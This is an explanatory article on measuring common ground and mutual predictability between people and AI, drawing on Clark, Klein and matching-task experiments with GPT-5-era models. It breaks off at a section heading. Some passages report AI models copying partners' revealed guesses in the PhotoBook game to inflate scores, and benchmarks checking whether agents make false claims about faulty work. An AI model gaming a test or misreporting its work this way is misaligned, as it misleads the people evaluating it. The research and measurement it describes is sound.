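# Measuring common ground and mutual predictability between people and AI

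## What are common ground and mutual predictability?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners in a joint task share, and know they share. Mutual predictability is each partner's ability to anticipate what the other will do. Psychologists developed the idea of common ground to explain conversation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with and through machines, extended it to teams in cockpits, operating rooms and command posts, and then asked what a machine would need to take part. Tests of how well AI systems work with people now draw on both fields.

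Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, describe an airline crew in a flight simulator. The researchers running the session had introduced a rare fault, a leak in one wing's fuel tank, but the crew suspected the gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was working hard to keep the aircraft level, but he was managing, and he assumed the other two already knew about the leak, while the captain assumed he understood the purpose of the question. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

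In what Klein and colleagues call the fundamental common ground breakdown, one partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know that he ought to have this knowledge, so he never asks, and his silence looks like confirmation. The first partner then interprets every remark on a false premise, and the misunderstanding grows until something happens that makes no sense to either of them. Anyone measuring common ground has to account for this, because a pair in the middle of such a breakdown can look exactly like a pair that is getting on well.

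### Shared information and common ground

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent them a joint email, her visit would have been common ground between them.

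On one definition, a proposition is common ground for a group if every member has the information, every member has the information that every member has it, and so on without end. In *Common Ground*, the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calculates how many separate statements people would have to keep track of under this definition. For n people and k levels, the number is n + n² + … + nᵏ. Nobody keeps track of that many. Even if they stopped at the fourth level, two people would need 30 statements, three people would need 120, and a guide with nine tourists would need more than 11,000.

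In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative based on an event or circumstance, such as a spoken agreement to meet at the British Museum at noon. The plan is common ground if both people have the information that the agreement took place, and the agreement indicates to each of them that both have this information and that they will meet at noon. Lewis's version is also more useful for measurement, because a tester cannot inspect layers of beliefs about beliefs but can easily supply or withhold a basis by briefing two partners together or apart.

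Clark also distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences people have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same community. Two paediatricians who have never met have only communal common ground, which lets them assume a great deal about each other's vocabulary and training.

### How people establish common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to common ground as they talk, and most later work builds on this account. Clark and Brennan call the process grounding, the back-and-forth by which partners establish that they have understood something well enough for their purpose.

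Their main example is a recorded exchange in which a man stumbles a little as he asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and only then does she answer no. Saying the words was not enough to ask her the question, because she had not yet understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, assuming that strong enough evidence from the partner will show that the partner has understood. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives that evidence, assuming that the speaker will register it. Until then the partner may be in any of four states: not having noticed that anyone spoke, having noticed but not heard correctly, having heard but not understood, or having understood. The woman had understood the first part of the question but only heard the last part, so she asked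 about the last part.

Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation look for positive evidence of understanding, rather than just watching for signs of trouble. This evidence commonly takes three forms. A listener can acknowledge what the speaker said with a nod or an "uh huh", take a relevant next turn, or keep paying attention. A relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question, also shows how the listener understood what was said. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation would ever end. Relevant next turns and continued attention prevent this because they show understanding without presenting anything that itself needs to be accepted first.

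How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan call the threshold the grounding criterion, which is met when both sides believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two friends, Don and Michael, arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar all evening anyway, he needs less assurance that Michael has understood the time. The criterion is higher when exact wording matters. In British calls to directory enquiries, for example, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. So an AI system that asks a question before every step is not necessarily better at grounding than one that rarely asks, and test designers have to specify the stakes before they can count a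 missing question as a fault.

Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort holds that partners try to minimise the total work they both do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. This explains why people often give imperfect descriptions on purpose. A speaker who had to identify an abstract figure called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the partner to confirm or improve the description. Composing a perfect description alone would have taken more work, and might have been impossible without knowing what the partner saw. The same principle explains why people prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction by the other person usually takes extra turns. It also predicts that partners who keep referring to the same things will need fewer words each time, which is what matching experiments measure.

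### What the medium changes

The easiest way to reach understanding depends on the channel. Clark and Brennan list eight relevant properties. Face to face, partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive each utterance as the speaker produces it, can signal at the same time, and keep their turns in order. Email has only the other two properties, which let the reader reread a message and the writer revise it before sending. Each missing property increases some of what Clark and Brennan call the eleven costs of communication, which include producing an utterance, changing speakers, delay and repair.

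Clark and Brennan describe a study in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump, either by telephone or by keyboard. Over the telephone, tutors first got the student to identify a part ("there's a little plastic blue cap") and waited for a yes before saying what to do with it. At a keyboard, they put the identification and the instruction in one turn, because typing and changing speakers took more effort. The medium also changes what silence means. A person who gets no reply to an email cannot tell whether the other person never received it, did not read it, did not understand it or chose not to answer.

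A typed chat with an AI system is much like a typed chat between people. Turns stay in order and earlier messages remain on the screen, but neither partner can nod to show understanding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) lists overlong replies and a tendency to settle everything in one turn among the habits that hinder grounding with AI. Typing encourages some of this in people too. The fair comparison for an AI partner in a text chat is therefore two people typing to each other, since a comparison with people talking face to face would attribute effects of the medium to the model.

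### "Grounding" a model in documents

In AI engineering, "grounding" a model means supplying it with documents or data and tying its answers to them. Clark and Brennan use the word for a relation between partners, not between an answer and its source. An assistant can quote a contract accurately while the user has a different contract in mind. Checking the answer against the text would reveal no error, even though the two have failed to understand each other.

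The two can overlap. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a document open beside a chat acts as "a grounding constraint of sorts". But having the facts does not ensure that a model handles common ground well. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) separates what a model knows from how it manages the knowledge it shares with a user, and looks at loaded questions, which take something for granted. For example, if a user asks why a minister resigned, and the model knows the minister did not resign but answers without correcting the user, it lets a falsehood into the common ground.

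### From conversation to work with machines

Klein and colleagues applied Clark's analysis of conversation to joint work in general. They call an activity joint only if the parties intend to produce something together and each party's actions depend on the other's. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and staple them together are working in parallel rather than jointly.

Such work depends on what they call the basic compact, a usually tacit agreement to support the coordination itself. Each party agrees to put some of its own immediate aims second, to watch for and repair losses of common ground, and to give notice before dropping out. They illustrate it with two drivers, Alice and Bob. Bob does not know the way home, so he follows Alice. If Alice has agreed to lead, she slows down, avoids running lights and takes a simpler route even if it is slower. If she has only heard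 from someone else that Bob may be behind her, she might take a single wrong turn by Bob as a sign that he now knows the way, and she may drive off.

The parties must also meet three further requirements. They must be mutually predictable, which means that each can forecast what the other will do and has a duty to act in ways the other can forecast. They must be directable, which means that one partner can deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, which supports the other requirements. For example, a relay runner who shouts "stick" gives the next runner a complete instruction in one word because both know the routine.

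Machines had trouble with all of this. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which pilots programmed altitude limits into the flight computer for an approach to one runway. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the computer deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 caught it too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and two recovered in time.

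In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a basic compact, and that the best future agents might be team members in the way a young child can be. That judgement came long before language models and is no guide to what current systems can do. Their observation that a machine may become harder for its user to predict as it adapts more to that user remains more relevant. A system can therefore improve on one requirement and get worse on another, which is a reason to score them separately.

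### What a test could observe

The same researchers, working with Robert Hoffman, divided these requirements into ten challenges for making automation a team player. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) still cites the list as an early answer to what a machine must do to take part in joint work. Several of the ten overlap, and sorting them by the evidence they would produce helps with measurement.

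An agent needs a working model of what its partners intend and whether they are having difficulty, and its partners need to be able to anticipate what it will do. A tester can check some of this by pausing the work, asking each side what the other will do next, and comparing the answers with what happens. Behaviour is predictable when it fits a goal the observer already knows, and legible when it lets the observer work out a goal they didn't know.

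Others concern whether the agent makes its status and intentions plain, picks up its partner's signals, and draws attention to the right things at the right time. Klein and colleagues describe autopilots that compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, until they can no longer do so and hand the surprised crew a badly unbalanced aircraft. Alarms at fixed thresholds do not solve this, since they tend to go off too early or too late. A tester can introduce a gradually worsening problem and record how long the partner takes to learn of it.

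Testers can assess directability, the negotiation of goals and collaborative planning by changing an instruction halfway through a task. They look at how quickly the agent responds, which parts of the old plan it rightly keeps, and how much work is wasted. The altitude limits were a failure of this kind, because the computer accepted the new runway but lost everything else.

The remaining things to measure are whether an agent keeps the compact and how much time and effort keeping it takes. For the first, a tester can count how often an agent that cannot finish its task says so. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark with eight dimensions of teamwork, takes a similar approach. In each test, a teammate creates a particular problem, such as handing over faulty work, and the score depends on whether the model checks the work, repairs it, tells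 the team and makes no false claims about it. Time and effort are even easier to record. Testers can measure time spent waiting for a partner, messages needed for a handover, effort wasted on the old plan after it changes, and time spent working out whose part went wrong.

Researchers can also use evidence other than behaviour. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules of thumb for designing and evaluating technology that supports joint activity. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) turns the theory into questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Ratings matter because people may stop using a partner they find tiresome, but they can miss misunderstandings, since the captain in the simulator would have rated his first officer's answer as perfectly clear.

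### Can an AI have common ground at all?

Poelitz and colleagues question whether mutual knowledge, belief and assumption are a sensible aim between a person and a language model. A model that adopts the user's phrase for an object may only be repeating words already in the text, without sharing a plan or goal with the user. Clark has a related worry. He calls artificial agents "nonstandard" because they have no biography and belong to no community beyond that of English speakers, so people who treat them as real partners are, in a sense, pretending. The point about biography is somewhat weaker for agents that keep records across sessions, though a record of past conversations is not in itself common ground.

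Whether people and language models can share common ground depends partly on what common ground is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of theories in which it consists of mental states, and on these theories there is serious doubt that a model can share it. In another family, it consists of commitments. If Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof and Barney goes along with it, both become answerable for the claim, whatever Barney privately thinks. Common ground then depends less on belief, but some difficulty remains, because a commitment is something one party can hold another to, and it is unclear what it would mean to hold a language model to its word.

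Researchers can build a benchmark without settling any of this. Poelitz and colleagues gave a person and GPT-4.1 a puzzle that they could solve only by acting together, tracking changes and repairing errors, and treated successful coordination as evidence of common ground. A sharper test varies what the partners share and checks whether their behaviour changes. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) did this with a card game in which a good clue should not be obvious to everyone. Some models had stories in common that two opposing copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had not seen. The stronger models used the stories and scored higher, although their clues often still gave the card away to outsiders. In further games, the testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same context and varied whether they told the two models that they shared it. This is the difference between Betty's separate emails and her joint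 one.

The distinction between presentation and acceptance can also be used to score agents. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of long conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user agrees in one history and moves on without replying to the proposal in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. An agent that chose between acting and asking by a fair coin toss would average 0.25.

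In October 2026 Chen and colleagues reported results for four light models (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash) under six memory conditions. The best of the 24 combinations scored 0.23. Access to the full history did not solve the problem, but labelling each proposal as accepted or not raised Qwen's score from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41. The results don't cover the strongest models of the time, but they show that a tester can find a failure of grounding, and partly locate it, without taking a view on whether the agent has beliefs.

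A pair can score well on coordination because one partner silently does all the work of keeping the other on track, so testers should also record who made the effort. The score may also go out of date within a single task. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that understanding reached at one moment may not last when an agent's course of action is open-ended, so a tester should measure more than once. With these two precautions, each requirement can be tested.

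| Requirement | Measurable question | What a test can record |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Do the partners hold the same picture of the task, and does each know what the other has and lacks? | Separate answers to the same questions, at several points; changes in behaviour when the tester supplies or withholds a joint briefing |
| Grounding | Does the agent treat something as settled only after its partner has accepted it? | Actions in paired cases that differ only in the partner's reply |
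| Repair | How soon does either partner notice a misunderstanding, and who corrects it? | Turns between a planted error and its correction; each partner's share of the corrections |
| Basic compact | Does the agent give notice when it cannot or will not carry on? | Announced failures as a share of all failures |
| Mutual predictability | How often does each partner correctly forecast the other's next action? | Forecasts in both directions, compared with what happens |
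| Clear status and intentions | Can the partner tell what the agent is doing, and whether it is in difficulty, before it fails? | Time between a planted difficulty and the partner's learning of it |
| Directability | How far, and how fast, can one partner change what the other is doing? | Delay before the change takes effect; work wasted in the old direction |
| Interruptibility | Can the agent take in a new, changed or withdrawn instruction, or stop, without losing the thread? | Success after an interruption compared with uninterrupted runs; constraints kept and lost |
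| Control of costs | How much work does coordination take, and who does it? | Words, turns, questions and waiting time for each partner |

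## How can a matching task measure common ground?

In a matching task, one person describes a set of pictures so that another can pick them out, and the two then repeat the task with the same pictures. The pictures have no obvious names, so if the two people settle on a short name that works, they almost certainly developed it together. An experimenter can count the words and turns they took to reach it.

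Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg devised the task, and Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published early experiments with it in the 1960s. Most later studies follow the version in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game of tangrams. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. After each round the experimenters told them about any mistakes, shuffled both sets and started again. Six rounds took about 25 minutes.

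The ice skater in the previous section comes from this experiment. The director first described the figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the placements were wrong.

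When partners converge in this way on the same, usually shorter, expression, it is called entrainment. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark later called the agreement behind it a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between two partners about how to see and name a thing. Some of the studies below call these pacts "conventions", a word that other researchers reserve for meanings shared by a whole community.

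### Why falling effort counts as evidence

A drop in effort is weak evidence of common ground by itself, because a bored director might also say less. But then the matcher would make more mistakes. If the director uses fewer words and the matcher stays as accurate, the matcher must be getting the missing information from somewhere else, most likely from what the pair established in earlier rounds.

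Elimination is one of two other possible explanations. As the matcher fills the grid, fewer cards remain, so each description can be shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw this in the first round, where directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. But elimination works equally well in every round, so the drop per position should have stayed the same. It shrank to 1.0 words in the second round and 0.4 in the sixth. By then the pairs had names that worked however many cards were left.

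The other explanation is that people may just get better at describing odd shapes with practice. In 1966 Krauss and Weinheimer showed that directors shorten their descriptions less when they get less evidence that the listener understands, which practice would not explain. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) found a similar dependence on feedback in 83 pairs who typed to each other online. Directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake, and the effect was specific to that figure. The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell from 75% in the first block of trials to 4% in the last. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports an experiment with 163 pairs in which some figures came up in every block and others only once. Matchers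 got faster at choosing, but more so for the repeated figures.

Pacts are also specific to the partners who form them. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words to settle a figure at first but only four by the sixth round. Hawkins and colleagues note that such labels do not transfer when a new matcher joins. Different pairs also settle on different names for the same figure. This matters for tests of AI because a model might produce the same wording for anyone.

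### Measuring it with an AI partner

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, adapted the task for people and AI models that can process both text and images. They replaced the tangrams with photographs of baskets. Their five measures include accuracy, which is the percentage of baskets the pair matches correctly in a round. They also include the number of words and turns, which measure effort. A turn is everything one partner writes before the other replies. Another measure is the length of a referring expression, which is the number of content words in the description of a basket, leaving out words such as "the" and "with".

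The fifth measure, relative lexical overlap, captures how much of a description comes from the previous round. If Wᵢ is the list of content words for a particular basket in round i, then

RLOᵢ = |Wᵢ₋₁ ∩ Wᵢ| ÷ |Wᵢ|

The fraction is the number of words the two descriptions share divided by the number of words in the newer one. It runs from 0 (all new words) to 1 (no new words).

Suppose a director begins with "tall round basket, two small loop handles", which has seven content words, and shortens it in the next round to "tall basket, loop handles". All four words come from the earlier description, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. A director who repeats all seven words also scores 7 ÷ 7 = 1.0, even though the first director has entrained and the second may only have copied. Researchers therefore need to consider the length of the description along with the overlap. A low score is not always a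 bad sign either. If the pair replaces "tall basket, loop handles" with "the laundry one", the overlap in that round is zero, although they may have just found the name they will keep.

The Jaccard index treats shortening differently. It divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two descriptions combined. The director who repeats all seven words still scores 1.0, but the one who shortens scores only 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. A study that uses this index will therefore tend to score verbatim repetition above entrainment, which matters when interpreting the results of Jones and colleagues below.

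### What happened with the baskets

Zeng and colleagues tested 89 pairs in all four combinations of human and AI directors and matchers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest of the leading models at the time, and turned off its reasoning so that it would answer at roughly the speed of conversation. All pairs typed, which makes the comparison with people fair. The director saw 12 baskets in a target order, and the matcher saw the same 12 mixed with a few extras. Partners kept their roles for four rounds, with a new order each time. The model had the full text of both partners' messages. People knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

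The human pairs behaved much as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would have predicted. Their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, and they used fewer words and turns in each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Another pair identified a difficult basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which was useful only because of their shared history.

Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies started more accurate than people, at 92%, but fell to 77% by the fourth round. They used about three times as many words as people did in the first round, and their descriptions never got shorter, averaging about 37 content words per basket at both the start and the end. Lexical overlap was around 0.6, at least as high as in human pairs, because the director kept repeating much of the same long description.

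Accuracy fell most in pairs with an AI director and a human matcher, which started at 85% and lost about 15 points a round. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher had the lowest first-round accuracy of the four combinations, and their accuracy did not improve. They also used the most words and turns. The table gives the average change per round; "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

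| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (points) | Words | Turns | Words in referring expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | +4.0 | −74.9 | −4.1 | −36.6 |
| AI and AI | 18 | −5.3 | +10.6 (n.s.) | −0.3 (n.s.) | −1.8 (n.s.) |
| AI and human | 17 | −15.3 | −24.7 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) | −37.3 |
| Human and AI | 22 | −1.1 (n.s.) | −129.1 (n.s.) | −5.7 | −32.0 |

AI directors with human matchers shortened their referring expressions about as fast as human directors with human matchers did. But their accuracy fell sharply, and the overlap in wording between rounds fell too, so they were replacing words that had worked with new ones. Measuring length alone would have made them appear to entrain.

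People noticed the difference. On five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, they gave human partners average scores between 4.25 and 4.88 and gave AI partners scores mostly below 3. Some matchers asked their AI director questions at first, then seemed to give up.

### Was it a failure of common ground?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, partly because the task also tests whether a director can keep a list in order.

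After the first round, AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In one transcript, the seventh basket was a brown bucket shape with a dark handle, but the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher replied "done". The two had probably understood each other but got the position wrong. Zeng and colleagues name such ordering errors as one of two causes of the steep decline with human matchers, along with the lack of entrainment.

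The same slip probably also lowers the overlap score, so the falling overlap isn't fully independent evidence. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract the descriptions from the transcripts, without showing it the pictures. If a director describes the cat basket as number seven, GPT-5 will likely record those words as the description of the bucket, and they will have little in common with the director's description of the bucket in the previous round.

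The next round of that game, though, does include what looks like a failure of grounding. The director described a basket that the matcher had already placed, and the matcher said so. The director answered that this was correct and carried on. A person would normally take "that was already placed" as a sign that one of the players had lost track, and would stop to find out who.

Nobody can yet say how much each kind of error contributed, because Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the order went wrong and had not analysed all the transcripts for repair. But they have published the dialogues, so another team could check whether each matcher chose the basket the director described, regardless of its place in the order.

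Reasoning also seems to improve accuracy a lot. In follow-up runs, Zeng and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.2 copies reason at low, medium and high effort. Of the 12 round scores, 11 were above 90%, and the three settings finished at 92%, 92% and 100%. They see no evidence of common ground because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right can improve by only one, so a steady rise was hardly possible. The larger problem is that they ran each setting at most twice, and a single basket is worth more than eight percentage points. They also tested reasoning only between AI partners, so the runs cannot show whether it would have helped the people matching for an AI director.

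Reasoning effort had no consistent effect in these runs. With high reasoning, the referring expressions shrank from 663 content words a round to 327 while accuracy rose, which looks like entrainment, although the total word count barely fell. With medium reasoning, the expressions grew from 361 words to 540. Pairs of different models did worse than two copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% accuracy whichever model directed, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 8% and 63%.

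The instructions may also have kept the descriptions long. The main prompt for the AI director asked for short turns, but it also required a list of the baskets that the matcher might confuse with the target and a description that ruled them out. This encourages detail in every round, whether or not the matcher still needs it. Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler prompt without the communication rules and step-by-step reasoning, and the pair's word count still did not fall, so these instructions cannot fully explain the long descriptions. Another message, sent to both roles, may have mattered more. It read "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although every round used the same 12 baskets in a new order. The director was also told, correctly, that the order had changed, but a model that took the first message literally would have had little reason to reuse a name from an earlier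 round. Zeng and colleagues do not report a run without that message.

### Same-type pairs and mixed pairs

A second experiment, from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of order by highlighting the target tangram for the director on each turn, so nobody had to keep a sequence. The matcher picked a figure without replying, and both partners then saw whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after each turn, and each of ten figures came up once in each of five blocks. The AI was GPT-5 with low reasoning, run in October 2025.

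| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, fifth block | Words per description, first and fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| AI and AI | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| Human and AI | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the fifth block |

Two copies of GPT-5 understood each other poorly at first, so their identical training alone did not give them a shared way to describe the figures. Their accuracy reached 86% after one block and was almost perfect by the fourth. Something in their shared history must have helped, even though their descriptions barely got shorter.

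People shorten their descriptions because speaking and typing take effort, as the principle of least collaborative effort predicts. A model has no comparable reason to use fewer words unless its training or instructions supply one. Common ground could then appear as higher accuracy for the same effort, and a tester who looked only for falling effort, the classic measure, would miss it. Long descriptions still take effort to read when the partner is a person.

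By the last block, the AI pairs also had about twice the lexical overlap of the human pairs. But Jones and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, so part of the gap arose because the AI pairs kept repeating long descriptions while the human pairs shortened theirs.

Mixed pairs improved but stayed far behind. One reason may be that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater, compared with 5% in AI pairs, which mostly used geometry or a mixture of the two. Pairs also reused more of a description that had succeeded than of one that had failed, except when GPT-5 directed a person, where there was no significant difference.

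Jones and colleagues then tested whether style alone explained the problem. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs now used about as many words as human pairs, and GPT-5 reused more of the descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved a little but remained well below that of human pairs. People took the model for a human 59% of the time, so many of them had a partner that seemed human but whose descriptions they still misunderstood.

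Given the same instructions, pairs of GPT-5 copies became both accurate and brief. Their results resemble the classic human pattern, but they became brief partly because they were told to. A drop in effort is therefore better evidence of common ground when nobody has asked for it.

Zeng's and Jones's experiments had different results for AI pairs, whose accuracy fell in one and rose to almost 100% in the other. The models, reasoning settings, pictures and feedback all differed, so the cause is unclear, though the need to keep 12 baskets in order is a plausible one. In both experiments, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs. This result is better supported, and it matters more for understanding how AI works with people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the pictures before they can build on each other's descriptions. If so, common ground depends on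 the pair, and a tester cannot infer how well a model will do with a person from how well it does with a copy of itself.

### When success or shared wording misleads

A pair can also score well without having understood each other. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, found this with PhotoBook, a game in which partners each see three photographs and talk to work out which ones they share. They ran 50 games each with pairs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared them with people over three rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But its pairs used 800 words in about 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. The models gave whole descriptions at once instead of building them up in small pieces as people did.

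Part of GPT-4.1's score came from models copying guesses that their partners sometimes revealed during the conversation. Copying could help because in 37% of the rounds both players happened to have the same correct answers, for example "shared, different, shared", even though their photographs differed. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher (out of a possible 6) in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than a tenth of a point. A prompt that warned against sharing guesses reduced this difference for GPT-4.1 to about a quarter of a point. A tester can avoid the problem by making sure that the two partners never have the same correct answers.

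Shared wording needs a similar check, since two speakers describing the same picture will use some of the same words even if they have never met. To measure this overlap, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs who were describing the same figure at about the same stage of the game. The artificial partners had experience with the figure but not with each other. If shared wording comes from a pact, real pairs should have more of it than artificial ones.

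Among people, the odds that a turn contained vocabulary the partners had in common were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in comparison pairs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary in both kinds of pair. The model's descriptions also stayed at around 90% of their original length, while people's fell to about 30%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 coordinates without forming pacts. Their control is good, but the result for GPT-5 is weaker than it looks. The model's turns averaged 59 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 7 for people, and almost any two descriptions of that length will have a word in common. Word overlap was already at 98% without any shared history, so shared history could barely raise it. The AI pairs also had less chance to shorten their descriptions. Each game ended as soon as a director gave away the label that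 identified the target, so the AI pairs referred to each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

A more direct test would be to change the partner halfway through. A director that has formed a pact with its partner should give a newcomer a fuller description and go back to the short name when the old partner returns, whereas one that is only repeating itself will give both partners the same description. This test would work with any model, and the length of the initial descriptions matters less because the test measures changes in the director's own behaviour.

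### Training and newer models

Models can learn to form pacts if their training rewards it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, to be understood and to keep messages short. The trained models formed pacts with human listeners, although only the model spoke. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models learned to shorten their messages by up to 26% in a text-only game. Long, unchanging descriptions therefore seem to come more from what developers reward than from a fixed limit of language models.

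The basket results come from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and newer models have since overtaken it. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the task on a later model. The closest later study, by Wang and colleagues (June 2026), used GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.2. The most useful rerun would pair current models with people, leave reasoning on and highlight each target for the director, so that losing one's place in a list no longer counts as a misunderstanding.

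## Does a shared view of the work replace talk?

A shared view of the work can replace some of the talk people use for grounding. In the tangram experiments, a screen hid each partner's cards from the other, so the director could rely only on the matcher's words. In much real work, each partner can also see what the other has done. If someone asks a colleague to move a paragraph in a shared document and sees it move to the right place, neither needs to say anything more. This makes common ground harder to measure, since partners who say little may be able to see that all is well or may have stopped checking.

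*Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004) gives the example of a helper who tells a worker to put one puzzle piece "kitty-corner" to another, meaning diagonally. If the worker puts it directly above, a helper who can see the work knows at once that the worker has understood the word differently, and can describe the position another way. A helper who can't see the work has to rely on the worker's report. The worker may wrongly believe he has understood, or may give an ambiguous report such as "It's above the last piece", which could mean directly above or above and to the right.

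### How people adjust when one of them cannot see

Robert Kraut, Darren Gergle and Susan Fussell introduced a puzzle for studying this in 2002. The helper sees a finished pattern of four pieces, and the worker follows the helper's instructions to rebuild it from a larger set, usually of eight. Software draws both screens, so the experimenters can show the helper all of the worker's progress, none of it, or a delayed or distorted version.

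In the 2004 experiment by Gergle and colleagues, 12 pairs of students solved such puzzles while talking to each other. They averaged 52 seconds per puzzle when the helper had a live view of the work and 77 seconds with no view. Delaying the view by three seconds raised the average to 70 seconds, which removed most of the benefit. With no view, the pairs said more than twice as often that they had understood, and the increase came mainly from the workers.

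The workers' own screens were the same in every condition, so what they saw gave them no reason to talk differently. They said more because they knew what their partner was missing. A tester could check an AI agent for the same ability by changing only what its partner can see, telling the agent about the change, and recording whether its reports change.

Lacking a shared view adds more work when people have to type. In *Persistence Matters*, Gergle, Millen and colleagues gave the puzzle to 16 pairs who communicated by text chat. Pairs with a live view needed 52 words and 92 seconds per puzzle, compared with 121 words and 197 seconds for pairs without one. Pairs solved almost all the puzzles correctly in both conditions, so they made up for the missing view with extra words and time.

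The shared view also let helpers stop as soon as they had said enough. One helper was typing a further detail when the correct piece appeared in the work area, so she deleted what she had typed and wrote "yah thats right". A longer chat history helped only the pairs without the view. They took 179 seconds with about six turns on the screen and 215 seconds with only one, while pairs with the view did equally well with either.

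### Understanding the words and knowing the state of the task

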